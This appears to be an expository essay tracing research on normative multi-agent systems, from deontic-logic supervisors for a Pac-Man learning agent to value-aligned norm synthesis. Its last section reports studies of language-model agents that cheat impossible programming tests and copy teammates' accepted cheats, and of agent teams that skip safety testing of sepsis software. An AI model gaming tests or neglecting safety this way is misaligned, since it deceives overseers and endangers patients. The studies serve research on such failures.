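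A second topic was how a system can answer questions such as "Why must I wear a face mask?" Joris Hulstijn and van der Torre held that the answer depends on the particular set of norms. Xavier Parent proposed finding it by retrieving the proof that leads to the obligation. In Governatori's version of the Chisholm example, the answer to "Why shouldn't I say that I'll help?" would be the rule for people who don't help and the fact that you aren't helping. Such a proof shows that the conclusion follows from the norms, but an explanation of a machine's behaviour must also show that the machine acted because of them. One working group therefore distinguished explaining how a system reached its decision from justifying the decision afterwards as acceptable. Its members disagreed substantially about the exact definitions of explanation and justification.

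Another group, including Jan Broersen, Frank Dignum and Parent, described a familiar cycle in commercial AI. A company's product violates a norm, and the company adds a constraint that makes this violation impossible. The product then violates a different norm, and the company adds another constraint. After enough rounds, the product's behaviour is neither desirable nor predictable. This is the field's old argument against regimentation, applied to products with very many users. The group distinguished between constraining a machine's environment, giving the machine norms, and giving it values to consult when norms conflict.

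LogiKEy, a framework that Christoph Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre published in 2020, lets researchers experiment with such norms. Deontic logicians have produced dozens of logics, and writing a separate theorem prover for each would take a lot of work. LogiKEy instead translates them into classical higher-order logic, for which good provers already exist. For example, "It ought to be that p" can become a statement that p holds in every ideal situation. A designer can then use the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL to look for proofs, counterexamples and contradictions. The usual objection is that higher-order logic is undecidable, so no procedure is guaranteed to settle every question. At the seminar, Benzmüller partly disputed the practical importance of this, citing recent work on speeding up proofs. Undecidability matters less when a designer is testing norms than when a robot has to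 act within a second. Parent and van der Torre had both co-written the 2013 book's chapter on normative reasoning.

### A supervisor for Pac-Man

The 2023 participants also discussed how to combine norms with reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. They compared two approaches. In one, the agent uses a logical reasoner to identify which actions comply with the norms, and in the other, the designer changes the rewards. Their example of the first approach was *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies* (2022), by Emery Neufeld, Ezio Bartocci, Ciabattoni and Governatori, who had introduced the system a year earlier.

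Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2021) tested the supervisor described in *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents* on the arcade game Pac-Man. Pac-Man earns 10 points for each food pellet, loses 1 point per time step, gains 500 for clearing the maze and loses 500 if a ghost catches him. After he eats either of two power pellets, the ghosts become "scared" and he can eat them for 200 points each. The researchers added a norm that Pac-Man must not eat ghosts. This "vegan" variant came from earlier work by Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues, who had taught the norm through rewards.

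The player has already finished training when the supervisor comes in. In training he learned a function Q(s, a), the total reward he can expect after taking action a in state s, and left to himself he takes the action with the highest Q. The supervisor sits between his view of the maze and that choice. At each step it translates the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts into facts, and a theorem prover for Governatori's defeasible deontic logic combines them with rules such as these:

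- ⇒ O¬eat
- scared, ghost in range to the north, O¬eat ⇒ O¬North
- Pac-Man at (2,3), ghost at (2,4) → ghost in range to the north

The second rule is needed because Pac-Man has no "eat" action. He can only go north, south, east or west, or stop, so the designer has to state when a move counts as eating. Under the researchers' cautious test, a ghost is in range if it is at most one cell from where Pac-Man would end up. With a scared ghost at (2,4), the prover derives O¬North, and the same test also forbids stopping. The supervisor removes both actions, and Pac-Man takes the remaining action with the highest Q.

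Sometimes no move complies, for example when Pac-Man is in a corridor between two scared ghosts. The supervisor then looks for the lesser evil. For each action it temporarily assumes that the action is obligatory, reruns the prover, and computes

score = rules applied − rules defeated

A prohibition on the action counts as defeated, so an action that breaks one rule scores higher than an otherwise similar action that breaks two. If several actions tie for the highest score, the player's own Q breaks the tie. The calculation takes polynomial time, but it doesn't account for how serious each violation is. A designer who wrote one prohibition as two rules would double its influence.

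The researchers trained a "safe" player that avoids all ghosts and a "hungry" one that hunts scared ghosts, then ran six tests of 100 games each. In the "vegetarian" variant, only blue ghosts are off limits.

| Player and norms | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game (blue / orange) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, no supervisor | 88% | 1189.4 | 0.02 / 0.03 |
| Hungry, no supervisor | 87% | 1503.5 | 0.89 / 0.81 |
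| Safe, vegan | 89% | 1193.4 | 0.01 / 0.02 |
| Hungry, vegan | 92% | 1211.7 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| Hungry, vegetarian | 94% | 1413.8 | 0.01 / 0.79 |
| Hungry, vegetarian, avoiding danger spots | 87% | 1336.2 | 0.00 / 0.88 |

With the vegan norm, the hungry player went from eating 1.7 ghosts a game to none, and his average score fell by 292 points. That is less than the 340 points those ghosts were worth. We can learn little about the norm's effect from the safe player, because he hardly ate any ghosts without it.

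The last row came from the supervisor's log, which records the state of the game at each violation. Pac-Man sometimes ate a power pellet and a blue ghost in the same move. The ghost wasn't scared when the supervisor checked, so the prohibition didn't apply. Neufeld and colleagues compare this to someone who does wrong but has no way of recognising it. They used the log to identify four places in the maze where compliance could fail, and added a norm against entering them. Violations then fell to zero, but the earlier rate of 0.01 per game was only one blue ghost in 100 games, so the improvement could easily be luck. The use of the log is more interesting than the number because it applies the field's idea that designers can learn from violations which norms to change.

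The paper's descent from research on normative multi-agent systems is unusually well documented. Governatori is a co-author, the reasoner runs on his logic, and the paper cites Boella and van der Torre for the distinction between norms that regulate behaviour and norms that define what counts as what. It also cites the 2013 book, but as part of a neighbouring field that is "not specifically concerned with the ethical behaviour of agents". Some of that field's central concerns are missing. Only one agent is subject to norms, since the ghosts wander at random, and that agent can't decide to break a norm when a compliant move exists. The supervisor mostly blocks moves that break the norms, and it has a procedure for when no compliant move is available.

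### From filtering actions to penalising violations

A filter of this kind checks only the next move. It can't keep Pac-Man out of a corridor where he will be trapped five moves later, unless a designer notices the problem and writes another rule. An agent trained with the norms can learn to avoid the corridor by itself. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) used the supervisor's verdicts to penalize the agent during training. The method needed a much smaller maze with a single ghost. The norm was now a more abstract duty of benevolence, with further rules to establish that eating a ghost isn't benevolent. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (2023) kept the filter but replaced Governatori's logic with answer set programming, and tested the result on 1,000 games.

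Other successors express the norms in linear temporal logic, which describes sequences of events with operators such as "eventually" (♢) and "until". Governatori had warned against this. At the 2023 seminar he argued that using temporal logic to model legal norms either leaves some of them out or gives legally wrong results. Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni (2022), in *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, still regarded the efficient use of defeasible deontic logic in learning agents as an open problem. The way round it was to stop trying to express the obligation and to describe its violation instead. An obligation to do α whenever β holds becomes

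♢(β ∧ ¬α)

which is true once β has held and α has not. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, attach a penalty to each such formula. (The name comes from the devices that keep droids obedient in Star Wars.) Rewarding compliance would seem equivalent, but an agent also complies with a norm while the norm doesn't apply. It could then collect rewards by prolonging the game and doing nothing.

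Penalties handle the Chisholm example easily. If the penalty is 3 for not helping, 1 for helping without saying so, and 1 for saying you'll help when you don't, then the total penalty is 0 for helping and saying so, 1 for helping without saying so, 3 for doing neither, and 4 for making the false promise. An agent that doesn't help therefore still has a reason not to say it will. Hansson's approach uses the same ranking. No contradiction can arise, because the agent adds up penalties and derives no obligations.

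The difficulty is choosing the numbers, which is the problem of w again. The 2024 method relied on trial and error. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2025), in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, treat each norm as a separate objective. The agent's reward at each step is

R′ = R − (r₁v₁ + … + rₙvₙ)

where R is the ordinary reward, vᵢ is 1 if the step violates norm i and 0 otherwise, and rᵢ is the penalty. They prove that if every state offers some action that is best for all the norms at once, there is a policy that minimises the expected number of violations of every norm, with later violations counting for less. If norms conflict, the designer ranks them and an algorithm computes penalties large enough to enforce the ranking. Because the agent learns about each norm separately, the designer can also switch one off by setting its penalty to zero. The paper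 was one of three to win a distinguished paper award at IJCAI, a leading AI conference, according to VCLA's *IJCAI 2025 Distinguished Paper Award for TU Wien Researchers* (2025).

Governatori isn't an author of these later papers, but they cite him on the limits of temporal logic and the treatment of obligations with deadlines. The algorithm for finding penalties adapts a method by Manel Rodriguez-Soto, Maite Lopez-Sanchez and Juan Rodriguez-Aguilar, whose work the 2025 paper cites. Lopez-Sanchez attended the 2012 seminar and co-wrote the book's chapter on how norms change. Lorini reviewed the dissertation behind the project, Neufeld's *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2023). This is a personal connection and doesn't show that his account of moral values influenced it.

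All these methods keep a table with a value for every combination of state and action, which limits them to small worlds. In *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026) replace the table with neural networks and return to a Pac-Man maze with two ghosts and 55 food pellets. The 2025 algorithm for computing penalties doesn't work at this scale, so they search for good penalties by training with different ones and comparing the results, without the guarantee that the algorithm provided.

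They also found that under a strict ranking, an agent in a risky environment may ignore its other norms and its task altogether, because any increase in the risk of breaking the top norm outweighs everything else. A driverless car that put avoiding collisions strictly first would never drive. Their replacement lets a large improvement on a lesser norm outweigh a marginal loss on a more important one, and they report better performance overall. This seems to me to be how people treat most norms, but it brings back the question of how much to weigh one norm against another.

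The move to penalties also brought back part of a problem that Neufeld and colleagues had identified in 2021. They had criticised methods that build norms into the learned behaviour, because such methods can't show why an action complies and need retraining whenever a norm changes. The 2025 version largely solves the retraining problem, and its norms are still readable formulas, but it doesn't provide a proof for each move as the supervisor did. Both designs also depend on being given the facts, such as whether a ghost is scared or in range. A game program can look these up, but on a street they would have to come from a camera and an image classifier, and an agent that misses a fact will miss the norm that depends on it.

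### Broersen on language models

The Pac-Man player has only the ethical rules a designer wrote down, whereas a chatbot built on a language model can discuss promises, theft and white lies at length. In his talk "The moral disconnect in LLMs" at the 2023 seminar, Broersen granted that this amounts to a weak form of ethical knowledge, but argued that the model can't use it as a basis for its own behaviour.

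According to Ciabattoni and colleagues, Broersen argued that developers add behavioural "guardrails" to systems like ChatGPT, but that none of the methods then in use did much to connect those guardrails with what the model can say about ethics. He suspected that the gap extends beyond ethics to knowledge in general, which would matter to anyone planning to use a language model to control a robot. He also reported an attempt to force ChatGPT into a performative contradiction, in which the model would act against the ethical view it was expressing.

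The argument is weak where it moves from the guardrails to the conclusion. Training could connect a model's ethical knowledge to its conduct even if developers never do so deliberately, because a model that has to refuse harmful requests may draw on what it has learned about harm. Whether it does is a question about the trained model, and neither the developers' method nor a performative contradiction settles it. People sometimes lie despite knowing that lying is wrong, but this doesn't show that their moral knowledge never guides them.

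A better test would give a model the same norm twice, first in a question about what someone in a given situation ought to do, then in a task where the model is in that situation and gains by breaking the norm. The experimenter would then change the norm and see whether the model's answer and actions both change. If only the answer changes, Broersen is right about that model. The test should include contrary-to-duty cases, since a model might refuse to break a rule yet be unable to work out what it should do after breaking one.

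At the same seminar, Ken Satoh presented a design that does not rely on the connection. His group uses a neural language system to extract the legally relevant facts from a written description of a case, then applies hand-coded legal rules to those facts to produce a judgment and an explanation of it. The language system can still get the facts wrong, but the outcome no longer has to depend on how well it distinguishes right from wrong.

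## Value alignment as the choice of norms, 2013 to 2026

Value alignment is the problem of making an AI system act in line with human values. The Pac-Man player got its norms from designers who had already decided that it shouldn't eat ghosts. A group of researchers in Barcelona started one step earlier, by asking which norms a designer should choose to serve a particular value.

The 2013 Schloss Dagstuhl book describes moral norms as norms that promote values a group shares. At the 2012 seminar, Gennaro Di Tosto of Utrecht had suggested putting values into the agents. According to Schloss Dagstuhl's report, he treated a value as a disposition to choose one state of the world over another. He proposed giving simulated agents variables for what they value, then introducing a new norm to see in which direction a cultural group changes. He also thought values could help with conflicts between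 norms. For example, if one norm requires a hospital's software agent to share a patient's records in an emergency and another requires it to keep them private, an agent that ranks safety above privacy has a reason to share them.

### Proposing norms and dropping them

Maite Lopez-Sanchez of Barcelona presented a method of norm synthesis, the automatic generation or selection of norms, which she had developed with Javier Morales and Marc Esteva. A regulatory authority watches the agents and proposes a norm whenever a conflict arises. The agents may comply or not, and the authority records what happens in each case. If they repeatedly violate a norm and no conflict follows, that is evidence that the norm is unnecessary.

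For example, a traffic junction might start with no rules. Two cars crash, and the authority proposes "give way to a car from your right". At the next crash, a third car happens to be waiting opposite, so the authority also proposes "stop if a car is waiting opposite you". Drivers then ignore the first rule 30 times and crash 12 of those times, so the authority keeps it. They ignore the second rule 40 times without a crash, so the authority drops it.

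This is more careful than changing a norm because violations are increasing, as Boella and colleagues had suggested in 2008. But 40 harmless violations are weak evidence that a norm is unnecessary. If one violation in 14 caused a crash, a run of 40 without any would still occur about one time in twenty. A rule against a rare disaster would look useless most of the time. The authority also notices only the harms it has been told to count as conflicts. If it looked only for collisions, it would abolish the rule that passengers need train tickets, because fare-dodging causes no collisions.

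Somebody therefore has to say what the norms are for. *Automating decision making to help establish norm-based regulations* (2017) has a society rank its values. A program gives each value a number that respects the ranking, then scores a set of norms by adding up the numbers for the values its norms support. Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues continued this work in *Moral Values in Norm Decision Making* (2018). Their co-authors included Morales and Michael Wooldridge, who had co-written the analysis of robust norms ten years earlier. A weakness of the method is that a person has to tell the program which norm supports which value. If the designer enters that a speed limit supports safety, the program never checks whether it makes the road safer.

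### A definition of alignment

In *Value alignment* (2021), Sierra, Osman and colleagues proposed judging a norm by its consequences, work they had first presented at a workshop in 2019. One of them, Pablo Noriega, had co-organised the 2012 seminar and co-edited the book. The paper cites the book for its notion of a norm, and it cites a study by Di Tosto and Frank Dignum of agents with values, so its link to the earlier work is well documented. Unlike that study, it leaves aside the agents' own motives. Noriega had taken the same institutional view at the seminar, where he discussed norms regardless of what the participating agents want.

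In their model the world is a triple (S, A, T), where S is the set of possible states, A the set of actions, and T the set of transitions by which an action leads from one state to another. A norm changes where actions lead. With a 20% income tax, for instance, payday leaves you with less money than it would otherwise. The alignment of norm n with value v, for agent α, is

Algnᵅ(n, v) = [Σₚ Σ_d Prfᵅᵥ(p_I[d], p_F[d])] ÷ Σₚ length(p)

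- p is a path, meaning a sequence of transitions that can occur with the norm in force, and Σₚ adds over all such paths.
- d is the number of a step within the path, from 1 to length(p).
- p_I[d] and p_F[d] are the states before and after step d.
- Prfᵅᵥ(s, s′) is a number from −1 to 1 for how much α prefers state s′ to state s with respect to v.

The result is the average improvement per step, and a negative result means that the norm works against the value.

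Their example is a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player gains 6 if both cooperate and 3 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gains 9 and the other player nothing. A graduated tax takes 3 from a gain of 6 and 5 from a gain of 9. To represent the value of equality, they measure the inequality between players who own x and y as |x − y| ÷ max(x, y). The preference for a step is the inequality before it minus the inequality after it.

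Suppose both players start with 10, α always cooperates, and they play two rounds. β can then play in four ways:

| β's two moves | Final wealth of α and β, no tax | Sum of preferences | Final wealth, taxed | Sum of preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 22, 22 | 0 | 16, 16 | 0 |
| Cooperate, defect | 16, 25 | −0.36 | 13, 17 | −0.24 |
| Defect, cooperate | 16, 25 | −0.36 | 13, 17 | −0.24 |
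| Defect, defect | 10, 28 | −0.64 | 10, 18 | −0.44 |

Four paths of two steps each give eight steps, so the alignment is −1.36 ÷ 8 = −0.17 without the tax and −0.92 ÷ 8 = −0.11 with it. Both values are negative because the players start out equal and can only become less equal, but the alignment is higher with the tax.

With this preference function the intermediate steps cancel out, so only the starting and final inequality matter. A society that went through years of extreme inequality and then recovered would score the same as one that had been equal throughout. Sierra and colleagues acknowledge that their formula gives all steps equal weight, and suggest that other versions could account for fluctuations or for how likely each path is.

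They sampled 20,000 random games of ten rounds. The graduated tax was best aligned with this version of equality whenever one player's strategy was fixed, but none of the taxes had an advantage when both played at random. They also tried three other preference functions for "equality". Under one of them, which the definition allows, the agent prefers whatever raises its own gain, regardless of equality. For an agent that uses this function and always cooperates, having no tax is best aligned with "equality".

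Researchers outside the Barcelona group reused the formalism in *Measuring Value Alignment* (2023), which also cites *Concrete problems in AI safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and others.

### The tax experiment

A designer who can score norms can also search for the best ones. Montes and Sierra (2022), in *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems*, ran such a search for a simulated society of 200 agents, ten of whom always try to evade tax. Each agent starts with random wealth between 0 and 100. At every step the program divides the agents by wealth into five groups of 40 and taxes each group at its own rate. It then increases the common fund by 5% and shares it out among the groups. It catches each evader with a set probability of at most one half and adds a fine to the tax owed.

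The search could vary 12 numbers: five tax rates, five shares of the fund, the probability of catching an evader, and the fine. Montes and Sierra scored only the state at the end of each run, on a scale from −1 to 1:

equality = 1 − 2 × Gini index

fairness = 2 × (share of evaders in the poorest group) − 1

The Gini index is a standard measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone owns the same, to 1. The search for good tax systems used a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of 100 candidates, mixes the numbers of the better ones to make new candidates, and repeats. It tested each candidate in 500 simulated runs of ten steps. The search could stop once a candidate scored above 0.9, so the "optimal" systems for single values are very good but may not be the best possible.

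The table gives the scores, with the Gini index and number of evaders they correspond to in brackets.

| What the search maximised | Equality (Gini index) | Fairness (evaders in poorest group, out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing; no taxes | 0.34 (0.33) | −0.59 (2.1) |
| Equality | 0.95 (0.03) | −0.28 (3.6) |
| Fairness | 0.60 (0.20) | 0.93 (9.7) |
| Equality × fairness | 0.71 (0.15) | 0.88 (9.4) |
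| The lower of the two scores | 0.74 (0.13) | 0.74 (8.7) |

The equality system taxes every group between 20% and 35% and nearly eliminates inequality, but most evaders end up among the richest agents. The fairness system takes 1% from the poorest group and about 70% from each of the two richest, where undetected evaders end up. It gives the largest share of the fund to the middle group and only 2% to the poorest, so evaders who become poor stay poor. Its fine is 56%, compared with 61% in the equality system.

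Montes and Sierra also calculated each norm's contribution by averaging the difference it makes over every order in which a designer could add the norms. Tax rates account for 0.50 of the 0.61 improvement in equality. For fairness, redistribution matters about as much as catching evaders or fining them.

This is an odd kind of fairness. The poorest group has 40 members and there are only ten evaders, so at least 30 of the people the system keeps poor have paid their taxes. Montes and Sierra notice that the system impoverishes many law-abiding agents, but the score doesn't count this as unfair.

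### Who decides what a value means

Montes and Sierra leave the meaning of each value entirely to the system's designer. They respond to the worry about side effects by saying that the designer can inspect the results, including how well a system serves values it wasn't optimised for, then revise the formulas and search again. The honest poor have no say in this process, though it helps a designer who cares about them.

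The paper by Sierra and colleagues allows for groups whose members have different preferences, but leaves open how to combine them. One of its questions for future research is which method yields the highest alignment. Choosing the method on that basis would be like picking a voting rule after seeing who wins under each. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) recommends asking when misalignment tends to arise instead of which values are correct. That may be a better question for diagnosing failures, but a search for tax rates can't start without a formula to maximise.

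Montes and Sierra argue that a formula only has to measure the goal that a value sets in one context. Equality might mean redistributing wealth in a tax system and sharing the chores at home, and one can check either goal against the facts. This is a reasonable defence of the Gini index, which economists already use to measure inequality, but not of the fairness score, which leaves out most of what people mean by fairness. In *A Computational Framework for Human Values*, Osman and d'Inverno (2024) wrote that nobody had yet proposed a foundational computational model of human values, although Osman had co-written the earlier definition. They proposed one based on social psychology.

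A more basic limitation of the simulation is that its evaders always evade and its honest agents always pay, so nobody hides money or starts cheating when the tax rate reaches 72%. Montes and Sierra say the model isn't a reliable picture of tax policy. They kept the agents simple to concentrate on the search, and they expect the best norms to depend on how agents reason. The experiment therefore shows only that the search works. *Multi-Value Alignment in Normative Multi-Agent System* (2023) extended the approach to five values at once and to agents who disagree about them, again in toy tax scenarios. *Elessar* (2020) took its values from a survey of users, but the agents that acted on them were still simulated.

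### Learning values from people's choices

Developers of language models usually use preference training, in which people compare pairs of answers, the developer fits a scoring function to their choices, and further training makes the model produce answers that score well. This is a large advantage when nobody knows how to write a formula for a value such as fairness. But the values end up spread across the model's parameters, where people can't read or amend them as they can a tax rate.

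Preference training also requires access to the model, which the host of an open system often lacks. Montes and Sierra chose norms partly for this reason. A marketplace, for example, can't retrain a visitor's software, but it can change its own fees and penalties.

*Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025) brings the two approaches closer together. It assumes that the options can be ranked by each value, and that each person combines those rankings using weights that add up to 1. A program then estimates the values and weights from people's preferences. If this model were applied to the tax experiment, anyone who gave equality less than about 78% of the weight should prefer the fairness system to the equality system, because the equality system does so badly on fairness.

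People's values also change, and so does the membership of a group. Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium*, set out a research agenda for keeping norms and values in line as this happens. Two of them, Marina De Vos and Munindar Singh, had co-written chapters of the 2013 book. Ajmeri and colleagues point out that existing measures of compliance don't distinguish people who agree with a norm from people who only fear the penalty. They would treat repeated violations as a sign that a norm no longer fits, but a single violation may be noise. This extends Lopez-Sanchez's idea from conflicts to values. The paper proposes measures but doesn't test any of them.

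### Cheating and responsibility among language-model agents

By 2026, companies were running teams of language-model agents that read and continued one another's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether cheating spreads in such teams, in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade writing code to suit particular tests. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail the test, or stop and report the fault.

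In most of the experiments, the agents used the same OpenAI model. Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. When agents could see a teammate's cheat that an automatic check had labelled "accepted", 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat cut copying from 96% to 68%. When an honest agent gave a warning before the system had accepted anything, 20% cheated, compared with 82% when the warning came after acceptance.

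Vaid's main explanation is that agents treat acceptance as permission. The label must matter, because agents copied identical code more often when the record marked it as accepted. But the code also shows agents how to pass an otherwise impossible test, which may be why many copied rejected cheats too. The effect isn't universal, since Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. All the tasks were programming problems, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments.

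These results challenge an assumption that Ågotnes and colleagues made in their work on robustness. They fixed which agents comply and then checked whether the norm still achieved its purpose. In Vaid's teams, one visible defector could turn most of the others into defectors, so a designer couldn't treat the number of compliant agents as given.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, studied a less obvious failure, in which no agent takes responsibility for the whole. In one task, a team of AI agents, one manager and eight programmers, built software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The software had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 a patient, but it was impossible to meet both requirements. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's software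 than for software built by a single agent. With Sonnet 4.6, the gap was 1 point. On a second task, recommending news articles, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models.

Teams were less likely to test the finished system or to fix the dangers they found. In the sepsis task, these differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. Srinivasan and colleagues then tried several remedies. Making one programmer the safety lead, with authority to change any file, raised the share of cases caught by 26 points on average. Having the manager write a safety specification raised it by 15 points, and doing both raised it by 32. The combination was also the most reliable remedy across models, though it only partly closed the gap for one model on the news task. Mutual review didn't reliably help, nor did telling all eight programmers that each was personally responsible for safety. All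 the models came from Anthropic, so other companies' models may respond differently.

Neither paper draws on research on normative multi-agent systems. Vaid's theory comes from psychological experiments on conformity. Srinivasan and colleagues start from studies of bystanders who fail to help in emergencies, and the multi-agent research they cite deals mainly with cooperation and with teams of language models. Both papers nonetheless address questions similar to those raised in research on normative systems. At the 2012 seminar, according to Schloss Dagstuhl's report, Frank Dignum asked how a norm for a group translates into norms for its members, and who is responsible when the group violates it. The sepsis experiment partly answers this for one kind of team, in which giving the duty to one agent worked better than giving it to everyone.

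Vaid's faulty automatic test would also have misled Lopez-Sanchez's authority if the authority had relied on it to detect harm. The authority would have detected no harm when agents repeatedly broke the rule against cheating, and it would have dropped the rule.
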